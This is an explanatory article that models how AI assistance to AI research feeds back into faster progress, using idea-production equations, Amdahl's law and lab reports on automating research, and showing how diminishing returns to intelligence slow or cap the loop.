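# AI that speeds up AI research: the feedback loop and how diminishing returns to intelligence would slow it

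## How AI gets better, and where returns can decline

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies now use their own systems to help build the next ones. Will this make progress keep accelerating, and what would slow it down?

People often call this process recursive self-improvement, but they use the term differently. According to METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, some writers use it for any feedback from a model's abilities to the improvement of models. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to cause faster-than-exponential growth, or for development that runs without people. "Feedback loop" is a plainer name that covers all of these meanings. Better AI helps AI research, which produces better AI, which helps more. Engineers have long used computers to design computers, so the strength of the loop matters more than its existence.

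### Good's argument

The classic case for a runaway loop comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that this conclusion depends on a step Good left implicit: the second machine must be able to design a third, the third a fourth, and so on.

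Good's argument contains no quantities. A machine that can design a better machine may still design one that is only slightly better, or take a long time to do so. If the first improvement is 10 points and each later one is half the size of the one before, the total gain never exceeds 20 points. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that Good's explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find, or if the loop runs short of something that intelligence alone cannot supply.

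Good did guess at the size of the steps. The computer scientist B. V. Bowden had said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to produce human brains by having children. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine, then at double the cost they could probably build an ultraintelligent one. This implies enormous returns to spending, but he gave no calculation to support it. He also expected that, until ultraintelligence arrived, people and machines working closely together would perform the best intellectual feats, and that these feats would attract large grants for further development. His intelligence explosion starts only after this period of collaboration, whereas today's feedback loop is already running during it, with people still doing part of the work.

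### What goes into a better model

A language model gets its abilities from training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict large amounts of text. Then, in reinforcement learning, it learns to solve science problems, write code and act as a helpful assistant (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). How good the model is depends on the training compute (the amount of calculation used in training), the algorithms (the model's design and training methods) and the data.

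Better algorithms and data come from research, which requires both labor and compute. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the labor into engineering (writing the code, setting up the infrastructure, overseeing the training) and research proper. People do some of this work, and AI systems do a growing part of both kinds. Ideas also need testing, usually by training trial models, so research uses experiment compute, which is separate from the compute for the final model. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining innovations used in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among those that took significant resources to develop, the compute required doubled every year.

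Speeding up one of these inputs speeds up overall AI progress by a smaller factor, because each input is only part of what drives progress. An AI that doubled the speed of engineering, for example, would not double the speed of AI progress. According to the essay *My picture of the present in AI*, engineering is part of the relevant labour, and labour is one input to algorithmic progress, alongside experiment compute. Algorithmic progress is perhaps 60% or 80% of all AI progress, and the rest comes from larger training runs and more spending on data.

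### What a gain in efficiency means

Researchers measure progress in algorithms by how much training compute it saves. In 2019 OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model. By 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues, developers could match GPT-2's accuracy at predicting text with one seven-hundredth of the compute, so algorithmic efficiency on this measure doubled roughly every nine months. Developers can also use the savings to train a better model. With methods twice as efficient, a company can train as if it had twice the compute. Researchers call the product of efficiency and actual training compute "effective compute".

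The feedback loop depends on the software level, A, which is the amount of useful AI work that a fixed amount of computing hardware can do. A rises as algorithms and methods improve. It is slightly broader than training efficiency, which is the usual stand-in because there are data on it. A method that lets a model be trained with less computation does not always reduce the computation needed to run it.

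Estimates of how fast efficiency grows differ widely. A statistical analysis in Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* found that the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year. Anson Ho's best guess, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), is tenfold, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined OpenAI's published figures on its models' error in predicting a fixed sample of the company's own code. The error had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The curve reflects both larger training runs and better methods, so it does not measure A, but it is a reason for caution about yearly rates estimated from older data.

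A single number for A also doesn't show where the gain comes from, and much of it may come from data. Ho notes that a tenfold gain in efficiency each year would imply a million-fold gain over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which seems too much for the modest differences in their design to explain. Better data could explain part of the gain. For example, DistilBERT, a small model trained on the outputs of a larger one, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute.

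The other complication is that some methods bring their full benefit only at large scale. Ho describes an experiment that compared the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 arithmetic operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Some of the progress that seems to come from new ideas may therefore come from a few old ones that help more as training runs get bigger. That benefit would stop growing if the amount of hardware stopped growing.

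### The equation of idea production

Economists had a version of this problem long before AI companies did. Many growth models of the early 1990s implied that an economy with more researchers would grow faster. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialised countries contradicts this, and proposed a model in which long-run growth depends on, among other things, how fast the population grows. His equation for the production of ideas is now the standard starting point for work on the AI feedback loop. In the notation of Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* it is:

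growth rate of A = θ · E^λ · A^(−β)

- A is the software level, and its growth rate is the proportional gain per year.
- E is research effort, the combined input of human work, AI work and experiments.
- θ (theta) is a constant that sets the overall pace.
- λ (lambda) is the effect of putting in more effort at the same time. If λ is 1, twice the effort gives twice the growth rate; if λ is 0.5, twice the effort gives about 1.4 times the growth rate.
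- β (beta) is the rate at which improvements get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that a given effort can achieve.

If effort is constant and β is above zero, A's percentage growth rate falls over time. When β is 1, A rises by the same absolute amount every year, and each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

How much must effort grow to prevent this? Suppose A doubles. The last factor in the equation shrinks by 2^β, and E has to rise until E^λ makes up the loss, which takes β/λ doublings of effort. Turned the other way up, each doubling of effort supports λ/β doublings of the software level. This ratio is the returns to research effort:

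r = λ/β

With λ at 0.5 and β at 1, for example, effort must quadruple for every doubling of A, and r is 0.5. When effort grows at a steady rate, cumulative effort doubles on the same schedule as current effort, so r is also the number of times A doubles for each doubling of all the effort to date. That makes it possible to estimate r from history, by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research inputs grew. (The estimates for software fall on both sides of 1.)

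The weak point of the equation is E, which combines researchers, AI systems and experiments into one number. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes all the inputs act on the existing stock of knowledge in the same way. The assumption lets them use data on human researchers to predict what AI researchers will achieve. But if AI adds a lot of thinking and no extra experiments, E may rise much less than the amount of thinking does.

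### Four meanings of diminishing returns

The phrase "diminishing returns" turns up in this debate with at least four meanings.

Ideas get harder to find because researchers tend to make the easy improvements early, and those that remain take more effort. Economists call this the fishing-out effect, and β measures it. Some kinds of improvement also have a limit. If the low-level code that runs a model uses 50% of a chip's capacity, improving the code can at most double its efficiency.

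Researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. This stepping-on-toes effect pulls λ below 1. It depends on how many people or AI systems work at once, whereas the effect of β depends on how far the field has already come. With λ at 0.5, a company that hurries by doubling its research effort for one year makes about 1.4 years' worth of progress. If it spreads the same total effort over two years, it makes nearly two years' worth, with the shortfall due to β. AI labour is prone to this duplication because thousands of copies can start work at once.

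Extra intelligence adds less and less to research. The returns to intelligence, φ (phi), are the percentage by which research effort rises when the software level, A, rises by 1%. If φ is 0.5, a hundredfold rise in A yields only a tenfold rise in effort. The value of φ depends on how much software improvements raise AI capabilities and how much those capabilities add to research. METR considers the step from capabilities to faster algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in the model.

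The usual textbook case sets φ at 1 without much discussion. Epoch AI considers a case where AI does all the research and thinking is the only input. Doubling the software level A then doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run, so E rises in proportion to A. Ord observes that this describes an explosion of labour, with more workers of the same quality, and leaves out the possibility that the workers also get smarter. Smarter workers could push φ above 1. However, φ is lower while research still needs people and experiments. If a lab spends its money efficiently and a fifth of its research budget goes on running AI workers, a 1% rise in their effective number adds only about 0.2% to research effort. φ can also change over time, rising as AI takes over more of the work and falling again when some other input runs short.

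These three determine how the loop behaves. If effort rises as A^φ while hardware and human staff stay fixed, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(φλ − β). Growth then speeds up as A rises if φλ is greater than β, or equivalently if the feedback strength, F = φ · r, exceeds 1. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a similar threshold from a "reproduction number", like the one for epidemics, which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. Fast progress is poor evidence of a strong loop, because large increases in spending and chips can produce it below the threshold. A system can also cross the threshold before any acceleration is visible.

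The fourth meaning of diminishing returns is that the same gain in capability may come to matter less outside the laboratory. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow capabilities that help to improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output. AI could become much better at optimising code, where a computer can check the result, while messier kinds of work change slowly. An accelerating loop might then bring little economic benefit, but it would keep accelerating, because the condition for acceleration does not include broad capabilities. They affect the loop only through revenue, since more useful AI earns more money to buy chips for training and research. This kind of diminishing returns can therefore weaken an expansion that depends on new hardware, but it has no direct bearing on a software intelligence explosion, the self-sustaining acceleration that would occur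 with the stock of hardware held fixed.

Authors use the letter r for different quantities. Some use it for the returns to research effort, λ/β, while Ord uses it for the growth exponent in the combined equation, "rate of change of A = k · A^r", where k is a constant. In the fully automated case, Ord's r equals 1 + λ − β. Both versions of r cross 1 when λ equals β, but they generally differ elsewhere. With λ at 0.8 and β at 0.4, the returns to research effort are 2 and Ord's exponent is 1.4. If both parameters are halved, the returns are still 2, but the exponent drops to 1.2. Converting one figure into the other therefore requires knowing λ and β separately.

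## How advice from AI could speed up AI engineering

In the equation for idea production, AI help counts as part of research effort, E. In practice, AI makes many small contributions to a repeating cycle of work. The overall speedup from each contribution depends on which step it helps and how long the other steps take.

### One turn of the research cycle

Ho's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* sorts AI research into six categories containing more than sixty tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the same scheme to classify the work of the company's coding agents, AI systems that can write and run code over many steps. Researchers decide what to work on, design the experiment, build the code and datasets, run the training, analyse the results and communicate them. They then use the results to decide what to work on next.

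Suppose a team wants its next model to be better at mathematics and has more ideas than it can test. People make all the decisions and do all the work, and an AI system only gives advice. If the system has read the research literature and the company's records, it can point out that a colleague tried one of the ideas two years ago and explain why it failed. High-level planning is still a minimal part of what OpenAI's agents write, but the amount they write is a poor measure of their influence on plans, since a suggestion that redirects a project may take one sentence and the resulting code thousands of lines.

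Suppose a team wants to test whether a model learns more if it sees the hardest problems last. An AI adviser can suggest the smallest trial that would settle the question and look for faults in the comparison. For example, if the model with reordered data also trains for longer, the team cannot tell whether the order caused a better score. Spending a few minutes to catch this beforehand can save the team from running the experiment again.

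Early chatbots wrote short pieces of code that engineers copied into their own files, and newer systems also check code that people have written. Anthropic found that automatically reviewing every code change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its claude.ai website. In research code, a bug can do harm without visibly failing, because the experiment still produces a number and the team may believe it.

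During the run, most of the advice is about breakdowns. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave the problem to Claude, the company's AI model, which tried one setting after another until it found an obscure debugging option that caused the crashes. This took about two hours and would normally have taken two to three days. At OpenAI, several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team has stopped holding them.

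Advice from AI can also help people understand their results. OpenAI's *From hypothesis to dashboard in an hour* (2026) describes how the researcher Aidan McLaughlin uses the company's coding tool, Codex, to turn his hypotheses about training data into interactive charts. Quick results still need checking. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a project in which agents rewrote scientific programs, and one rewritten method gave plausible results overall but contained a wrongly scaled correction factor.

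The last step is to decide what to do next, and Anthropic has tested models on this. It chose 129 moments from real work sessions in early 2026 when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. Models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. Anthropic's best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and its best model of April 2026 won 64%. But on another 127 moments, when the researcher's next step had been strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

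A researcher does not know at the time whether a decision is one of the weak ones. If one in five were, the AI's suggestion would be better about 29% of the time (64% of the time for the weak fifth and 20% for the rest), so following it blindly would be a mistake. But a researcher who can recognise the better of two ideas when shown both would gain in those 29% of cases, and in the others would lose only the time spent reading the suggestion. An AI can therefore be a useful adviser well before its judgement is as good as the researcher's.

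### Saving hours

Advice can speed up research by three routes, of which the most familiar is saving people's time. Suppose one turn of the cycle takes 100 hours. AI helps with a fraction f of the work and makes that part s times faster, while the rest takes as long as before. Then:

overall speed = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose a cycle of work takes 100 hours. If AI makes half of the work ten times faster, the cycle takes 55 hours (50 unchanged plus 5), so it runs 1.8 times as fast. If AI speeds up nine tenths of the work by the same factor, the cycle takes 19 hours (10 unchanged plus 9) and runs 5.3 times as fast. Computer scientists call this relationship Amdahl's law. The table gives the overall speedup for other values.

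| Share of the work that AI helps with | That share goes 2 times faster | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Nine tenths | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99 hundredths | 2.0 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

When AI helps with half the work, making that half 100 times faster instead of 10 times faster adds very little to the overall speed of the project. Using AI for a larger share of the work adds much more.

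The formula also helps in interpreting old forecasts. In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, from 2024, the two most optimistic participants expected that within five years agents would write code and run experiments from a plain description. Their accounts of how they spent their time suggested that this could automate half or more of their work. Automating exactly half would make them at most twice as fast. A more pessimistic participant put the extreme upper limit at a productivity gain of 20–50%. A researcher would gain 50% if AI did a third of the work instantly, so the forecasts were closer in the share of work automated than they sound.

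As AI speeds up some tasks, the others take up a larger share of the total time. In the 19-hour cycle, the tenth of the work that AI did not help with takes 10 hours, more than half the total. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to become the important bottlenecks, and mentions computing power as another limit. At Anthropic, engineers now produce so much code with AI that human review has become a bottleneck.

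Some of this review is new work, which the formula leaves out. If checking what the AI did adds 10 hours to the 55-hour cycle, the cycle takes 65 hours and the gain drops from 1.8 to 1.5.

People also do more of whatever work AI has made easier, whereas the formula assumes that they go on doing the same work. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's systems by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the job would have taken a person four years. Anthropic cites it as work that would not have been done otherwise, so the company gained the fixes without saving four years of anyone's time. Adding up the hours that AI work would have taken people therefore overstates how much faster research is going.

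### Wasting fewer experiments

Advice can also help a team choose better experiments, which is useful even if nobody works faster. Suppose a team has enough computing power for 100 trial runs, and one run in ten produces a useful finding, so it gets 10 findings. If better advice raises the share to one in five, the team gets 20 from the same amount of computing power.

The adviser could have an effect of this size by recognising failing runs early, even if its ideas are no better than the team's. If the team stops each of the nine failures halfway through, a finding takes 5.5 runs' worth of computing (one full run and nine halves), so the budget yields 1.8 times as many findings. But the team might also stop some runs that start badly and would have ended well.

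Advice about what to test matters most where compute for experiments is scarcer than researchers' time. The possible gain depends on how often a team's experiments already succeed. If one in ten succeeds, advice can increase the team's findings at most tenfold, and if half succeed, it can at most double them.

The success rate can also be misleading. A team can raise it by asking easier questions, but if the findings are then less important, twice as many of them won't mean twice the progress. Failed experiments also have some value because they rule things out. Anthropic's test of next steps is relevant, but it compared single decisions within a session and did not measure how many experiments succeeded.

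### Making the training code faster

Third, AI could find improvements to the code that trains and runs models. A change that cuts the compute needed for training by 10% directly raises the software level, A. It also lets researchers run about 11% more trials on the same chips, which helps them find further improvements.

An early example is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes it as a coding agent for improving algorithms, including those used to train the models it runs on. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become the basis for further changes. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had made an important operation in training its Gemini models 23% faster, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%. By Amdahl's law, the operation must have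 taken up only about a twentieth of the training time. A 1% saving is valuable to a company that spends vast sums on training, but it does little to speed up research.

Anthropic runs a similar exercise with each model it releases. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

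The comparison between models, and with the human, shows a very large gain in skill within a year. Anthropic warns against reading the 52-fold figure as a speed-up of real training, because the result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Engineers have already worked hard on the code that trains the largest models, so there is less left to improve. Even if that code ran 52 times faster, choosing questions, preparing data and interpreting results would take as long as before.

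In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy built a small public version of such a search, called autoresearch. An agent edits a single file of training code for a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the change only if the error on held-out text goes down (*vibe research*, 2026). Karpathy left it running for about two days on code that an expert had already tuned, and it found around 20 improvements. These also worked on a larger model, though one still tiny by industry standards, and cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

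AI does well at these tasks partly because a computer can score each attempt automatically, within minutes in the case of autoresearch. An agent can succeed even if most of its attempts fail, because bad attempts waste little time and the test filters them out. Automatically testing whether a research question was worth asking is much harder. Finding out may take months, and the answer depends on what the team would have found by working on something else.

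### From advice to automation

AI can do more or less of a given task. When a training run crashes, a researcher using AI for advice might ask it for the likely cause and make the repair by hand. A researcher who delegates the task might tell an agent to get the run working again and check only the outcome. Under full automation, an AI system would notice the crash, repair it and continue the project without being asked.

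Companies have a strong reason to move from advice to delegation, because advice takes time to read. If a researcher needs ten minutes to understand and carry out a suggestion for a task that used to take an hour, the task can't go more than six times faster, however good the suggestion is. Delegation removes much of that limit and lets one person direct several agents at once, but people see less of how the work was done. According to OpenAI, by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays of eight hours for every workday of human labour.

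According to the *Technical primer* published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) on 30 November 2026, AI agents now write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test their own ideas. People still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. AISI calls the growing delegation of research work to AI "AI R&D automation".

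Anthropic has tried to measure how automated its own AI research and development is, using Epoch AI's scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (AI works entirely by itself). GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites Anthropic's finding that in August 2026, AI systems completed 26% of this work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, AI was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work and fully autonomous in none of it. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and had Claude models rate them, so the figures depend on how well Claude can judge its own part in the work.

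People still often have to step in when AI agents are given work. OpenAI says it has built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Yet over the six months before it published its September figures, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Agents' ability to work alone also varies a lot by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures from November, in which agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models.

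In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents researched how to use a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method the agents found did not carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

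Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, got a much weaker result. They asked recent models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had just published and the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the published method's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. One difference between the two tests is that Anthropic's agents competed with two people who had a week, while Owen and Bye's had to match an idea good enough to publish. The second standard is harder to meet, but it is closer to what an AI would have to do to keep the field advancing without people.

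METR studied how AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to Globaia's summary, the resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, found that the speed-up came mainly from AI assisting researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, the summary says, though researchers at the company described "signs of life".

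## What steep diminishing returns do to the speed of the loop

An AI that helps with research can keep improving even as each improvement adds less to research than the last. The feedback loop still continues, and the equation for idea production shows how much faster it eventually gets. The numbers below illustrate how the model behaves and are not forecasts.

### One push, followed round the loop

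Research effort, E, has two sources. People and hardware come from outside the loop, and H stands for their combined amount. AI help multiplies what they achieve:

E = H · A^φ

Let the software level A be 1 when AI starts to help, so that research effort then equals H. Each doubling of A raises research effort by 41% if φ is 0.5, and by 19% if φ is 0.25.

Suppose φ = 0.5 and r = 1.2, and a company adds 1% to its outside inputs, once. In time, the extra effort makes its software 1.2% better than it would have been. The better software adds half that percentage, 0.6%, to research effort, which in time improves the software by another 0.72%. The next round adds 0.43%, and the one after that 0.26%. Each gain is 0.6 times the one before, because each round multiplies it by φ and r, whose product is the feedback strength, F. The gains add up to 3%, which is 2.5 times the 1.2% the company would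 have gained without AI help.

The sum 1 + F + F² + … equals 1/(1 − F) as long as F is below 1. If F is 1 or more, the rounds don't shrink and the sum has no limit.

The same multiplier applies to the pace of progress when outside inputs grow all the time, at a steady rate n. Putting E = H · A^φ into the idea-production equation gives:

growth rate of A = θ · H^λ · A^(λφ − β)

For growth to be steady, the right-hand side must stay constant. The factor H^λ grows at rate λn. If A grows at rate g, the last factor shrinks at rate (β − λφ)g. The two cancel when λn = (β − λφ)g, so:

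g = λn / (β − λφ)

Dividing the numerator and denominator by β gives g = rn / (1 − F). Without feedback, φ is 0 and the growth rate is rn, so feedback multiplies the growth rate by 1/(1 − F).

| φ | Extra effort from each doubling of A | F, if r = 1.2 | Lasting pace, compared with no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | the same |
| 0.25 | 19% | 0.3 | 1.4 times |
| 0.5 | 41% | 0.6 | 2.5 times |
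| 0.75 | 68% | 0.9 | 10 times |
| 1 | 100% | 1.2 | runaway growth, with no steady pace |

Diminishing returns to intelligence don't stop AI from speeding up research, and the loop can still be fast below the threshold. At ten times the old pace, a decade of progress takes a year. Ord points out that a tenfold speed-up would bring many of the dangers of an intelligence explosion even if the curve kept its ordinary shape.

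The value r = 1.2 is only a convenient one, slightly above 1. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) also gives 1.2 as its median estimate of "returns to software R&D", but that estimate is for a company where AI does all the research, and it already allows for a fixed supply of experiment compute. Its assumptions correspond to φ = 0.5 and r = 2.4, so its 1.2 is the product of the two, which is F, not r.

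φ is itself the product of two links, from software to capabilities and from capabilities to research effort. If 1% more efficiency raises capabilities by 0.5%, and 1% more capability raises research effort by 0.8%, φ is 0.4. A weak link anywhere in this chain weakens the whole loop.

### Small differences near the threshold

In the table, raising φ from 0.25 to 0.5 adds about as much as the old pace, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.75 adds 7.5 times the old pace. The second gain is larger because the multiplier divides by 1 − F, which is close to zero when F is close to 1. Raising F from 0.3 to 0.4 increases the multiplier from 1.4 to 1.7, but raising F from 0.8 to 0.9 increases it from 5 to 10. An F of 0.99 would make it 100.

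Errors in measuring r also matter much more when F is close to 1. Suppose a researcher estimates r at 1.2 and the true value is 5% higher, at 1.26. If φ is 0.25, the multiplier is 1.46 instead of 1.43. If φ is 0.75, it is 18 instead of 10. If φ is 0.8, the same error takes F from 0.96 to just over 1, and the prediction changes from 25 times the old pace to runaway growth. As Ord notes, measurements of AI progress are rough and noisy, so near the threshold it would be extremely hard to predict from them how the loop will behave.

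### Why the new pace takes years to arrive

When AI starts to help, A^φ is 1, so the help adds nothing at first. The extra effort grows only as the software improves. Those improvements also use up the easier ideas, which holds the pace back more and more until it settles at the new level.

If M is the final multiplier, 1/(1 − F), then after t years the pace, as a multiple of the old one, is:

M / (1 + (M − 1) · e^(−λnt))

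This is an S-shaped curve when F is below 1. The table below shows the pace if outside inputs double every year, λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5 (so r is 1.2).

| φ | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.75 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 4.7 | 8.8 | 10 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 3.1 | infinite after 4.3 years | – | – |

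The higher the final pace, the longer the loop takes to reach it. Covering half the distance from the old pace to the new one takes three years with φ at 0.5 and almost six with φ at 0.75. After one year, the four cases are still too close together for a company whose progress had sped up by half to reliably tell whether it was heading for a modest lasting gain or for runaway growth.

These times depend on how fast staff and hardware grow. If outside inputs doubled only every two years, every stage would take twice as long. Recent growth has been faster than one doubling a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff numbers at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year.

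Davidson, Halperin and colleagues write in World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that if the feedback is only just strong enough for explosive growth, the acceleration may take many decades to show. Their 2026 paper, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, models a whole economy in which research also benefits from the money that higher output brings in.

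Below the threshold, the benefits of feedback also arrive late. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* simulates progress towards a fixed limit. Without feedback, AI gets halfway to the limit in 24 years and four fifths of the way in 96. Adding feedback that stays below the threshold throughout brings the halfway point forward by less than 3 years and the four-fifths point by about 22. The dates depend on assumed parameters, but the later milestone moves more because feedback compounds.

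### When AI help grows more and more slowly

So far φ has been constant, so every doubling of the software level raises effort by the same percentage. Diminishing returns could be steeper. Suppose every doubling instead adds the same *amount* of effort, equal to half of H, the effort that the outside inputs supply. AI help then grows with the logarithm of A, and total research effort is twice H after two doublings, three times H after four and six times H after ten.

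The help keeps growing, but each doubling adds a smaller percentage to the total. φ starts at 0.72, falls to 0.24 after four doublings and 0.12 after ten, and continues to approach zero. The multiplier 1/(1 − F) therefore approaches 1, and the pace gradually returns to its old level.

With the same values of λ, β and n as before, the pace peaks at about 1.4 times the old one after two and a half years, then falls to about 1.3 times after five years and 1.15 times after ten. Because the curve bends, a forecaster who correctly measured φ as 0.72 at the start and assumed it would stay there would have wrongly predicted a lasting pace more than seven times the old one.

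Even as progress slows toward its old pace, the company's software remains better than it would have been without AI help, and its lead keeps growing, though ever more slowly.

### When AI help has a ceiling

AI's help may also stop growing. If AI did nine tenths of the work instantly and people's time were the only constraint, Amdahl's law would cap the speed-up at tenfold, however good the AI became. Effort would then be ten times H and could grow only as fast as H, so φ would be zero and the pace would return to rn.

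The lasting gain is in the level of the software. In steady growth, multiplying effort by 10 multiplies the software level by 10^r. With r at 1.2, that is about 16 times, or four doublings. If outside inputs double every year, they would take about 3.3 years to grow tenfold without any help from AI, so the company ends up about 3.3 years ahead of where it would have been and stays that far ahead.

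The pace of progress along the way depends on how quickly the help arrives. If all of it came at once, the pace would jump to about four times the old one (10^0.6, since λ is 0.6), then fall to twice the old pace after a year and 1.1 times after five years. If the help came gradually, the peak would be lower and the speed-up would last longer, but the eventual gain would still be about 16 times. Even if F is above 1 on the way to the ceiling, so that the loop runs away for a while, the eventual gain is the same.

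A ceiling can rise if AI learns to do more of the work. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models research as a large set of tasks, some of which only people can do. As AI takes over tasks, people concentrate on those that remain. If AI labour were unlimited and extra work on one task could not make up for too little work on another, automating half the tasks would cap research effort at twice what people alone could achieve, and automating nine tenths would cap it at ten times, as in Amdahl's law. Tadepalli's estimates allow some substitution between tasks, which raises these caps to about 6 times and 370 times.

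In this model, φ settles in the long run at the smaller of two percentages: how much a 1% improvement in technology increases the supply of AI labour from the same chips, and how much it raises the ceiling. If the ceiling is fixed, the second percentage is zero, so φ settles at zero however much AI labour there is. But φ can stay high if AI keeps taking over the remaining tasks fast enough, even though people always do some of the work.

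### If people and hardware stop growing

A software intelligence explosion, by definition, has to continue without more hardware. If the outside inputs stay fixed, n is zero, and the formula for steady growth gives zero for any F below 1, because a damped loop only multiplies growth that comes from outside it. The software still improves, but its percentage growth rate falls towards zero.

In the idea-production equation with H fixed, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λφ − β), so each doubling of A takes 2^(β − λφ) times as long as the one before. In the textbook case of full automation, φ is 1. If researchers also never duplicate each other's work, λ is 1. If the first doubling then takes a year, r alone determines how long each later doubling takes.

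| r | β | Successive doubling times, in years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1, 2, 4, 8, … | A rises in a straight line |
| 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, … | A grows exponentially |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1, 0.71, 0.5, 0.35, … | A becomes infinite after about 3.4 years |

In the first row, A starts at 1 and gains one unit every year, so the first doubling takes one year, the second takes two, and the third takes four. After ten years, A is 11 times its starting level, compared with 1,024 times in the second row. In both cases, AI has automated all the research, and the researchers get better in step with the software. But in the first row, the difficulty of finding improvements rises fast enough to cancel the whole benefit of having better researchers.

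Ben Hoffman reaches the linear result by a different route in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*. He starts from a model in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, where "recalcitrance" means the amount of work it takes to raise a system's intelligence by one unit. Because the system improves itself, its intelligence is also the amount of work it can do per unit of time. Hoffman suggests that a more intelligent system may be more complex, and so take more intelligence to understand and improve. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, a system twice as intelligent works twice as fast but needs twice as much work to gain the next unit, so each unit takes the same time and intelligence grows linearly.

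This is the r = 0.5 case in the table. With λ at 1, the effort needed to add one unit to A is proportional to A^(β − 1). If β is 2, that effort rises in proportion to A, as in Hoffman's example. If β is 1.5, the effort rises with the square root of A and r is two thirds. Each doubling then takes 1.4 times as long as the last, and A grows with the square of time, which is faster than linear but slower than any exponential. If β is 1, each unit takes the same effort and growth is exponential. If β is 0.5, each unit takes less effort than the one before and growth is faster than exponential.

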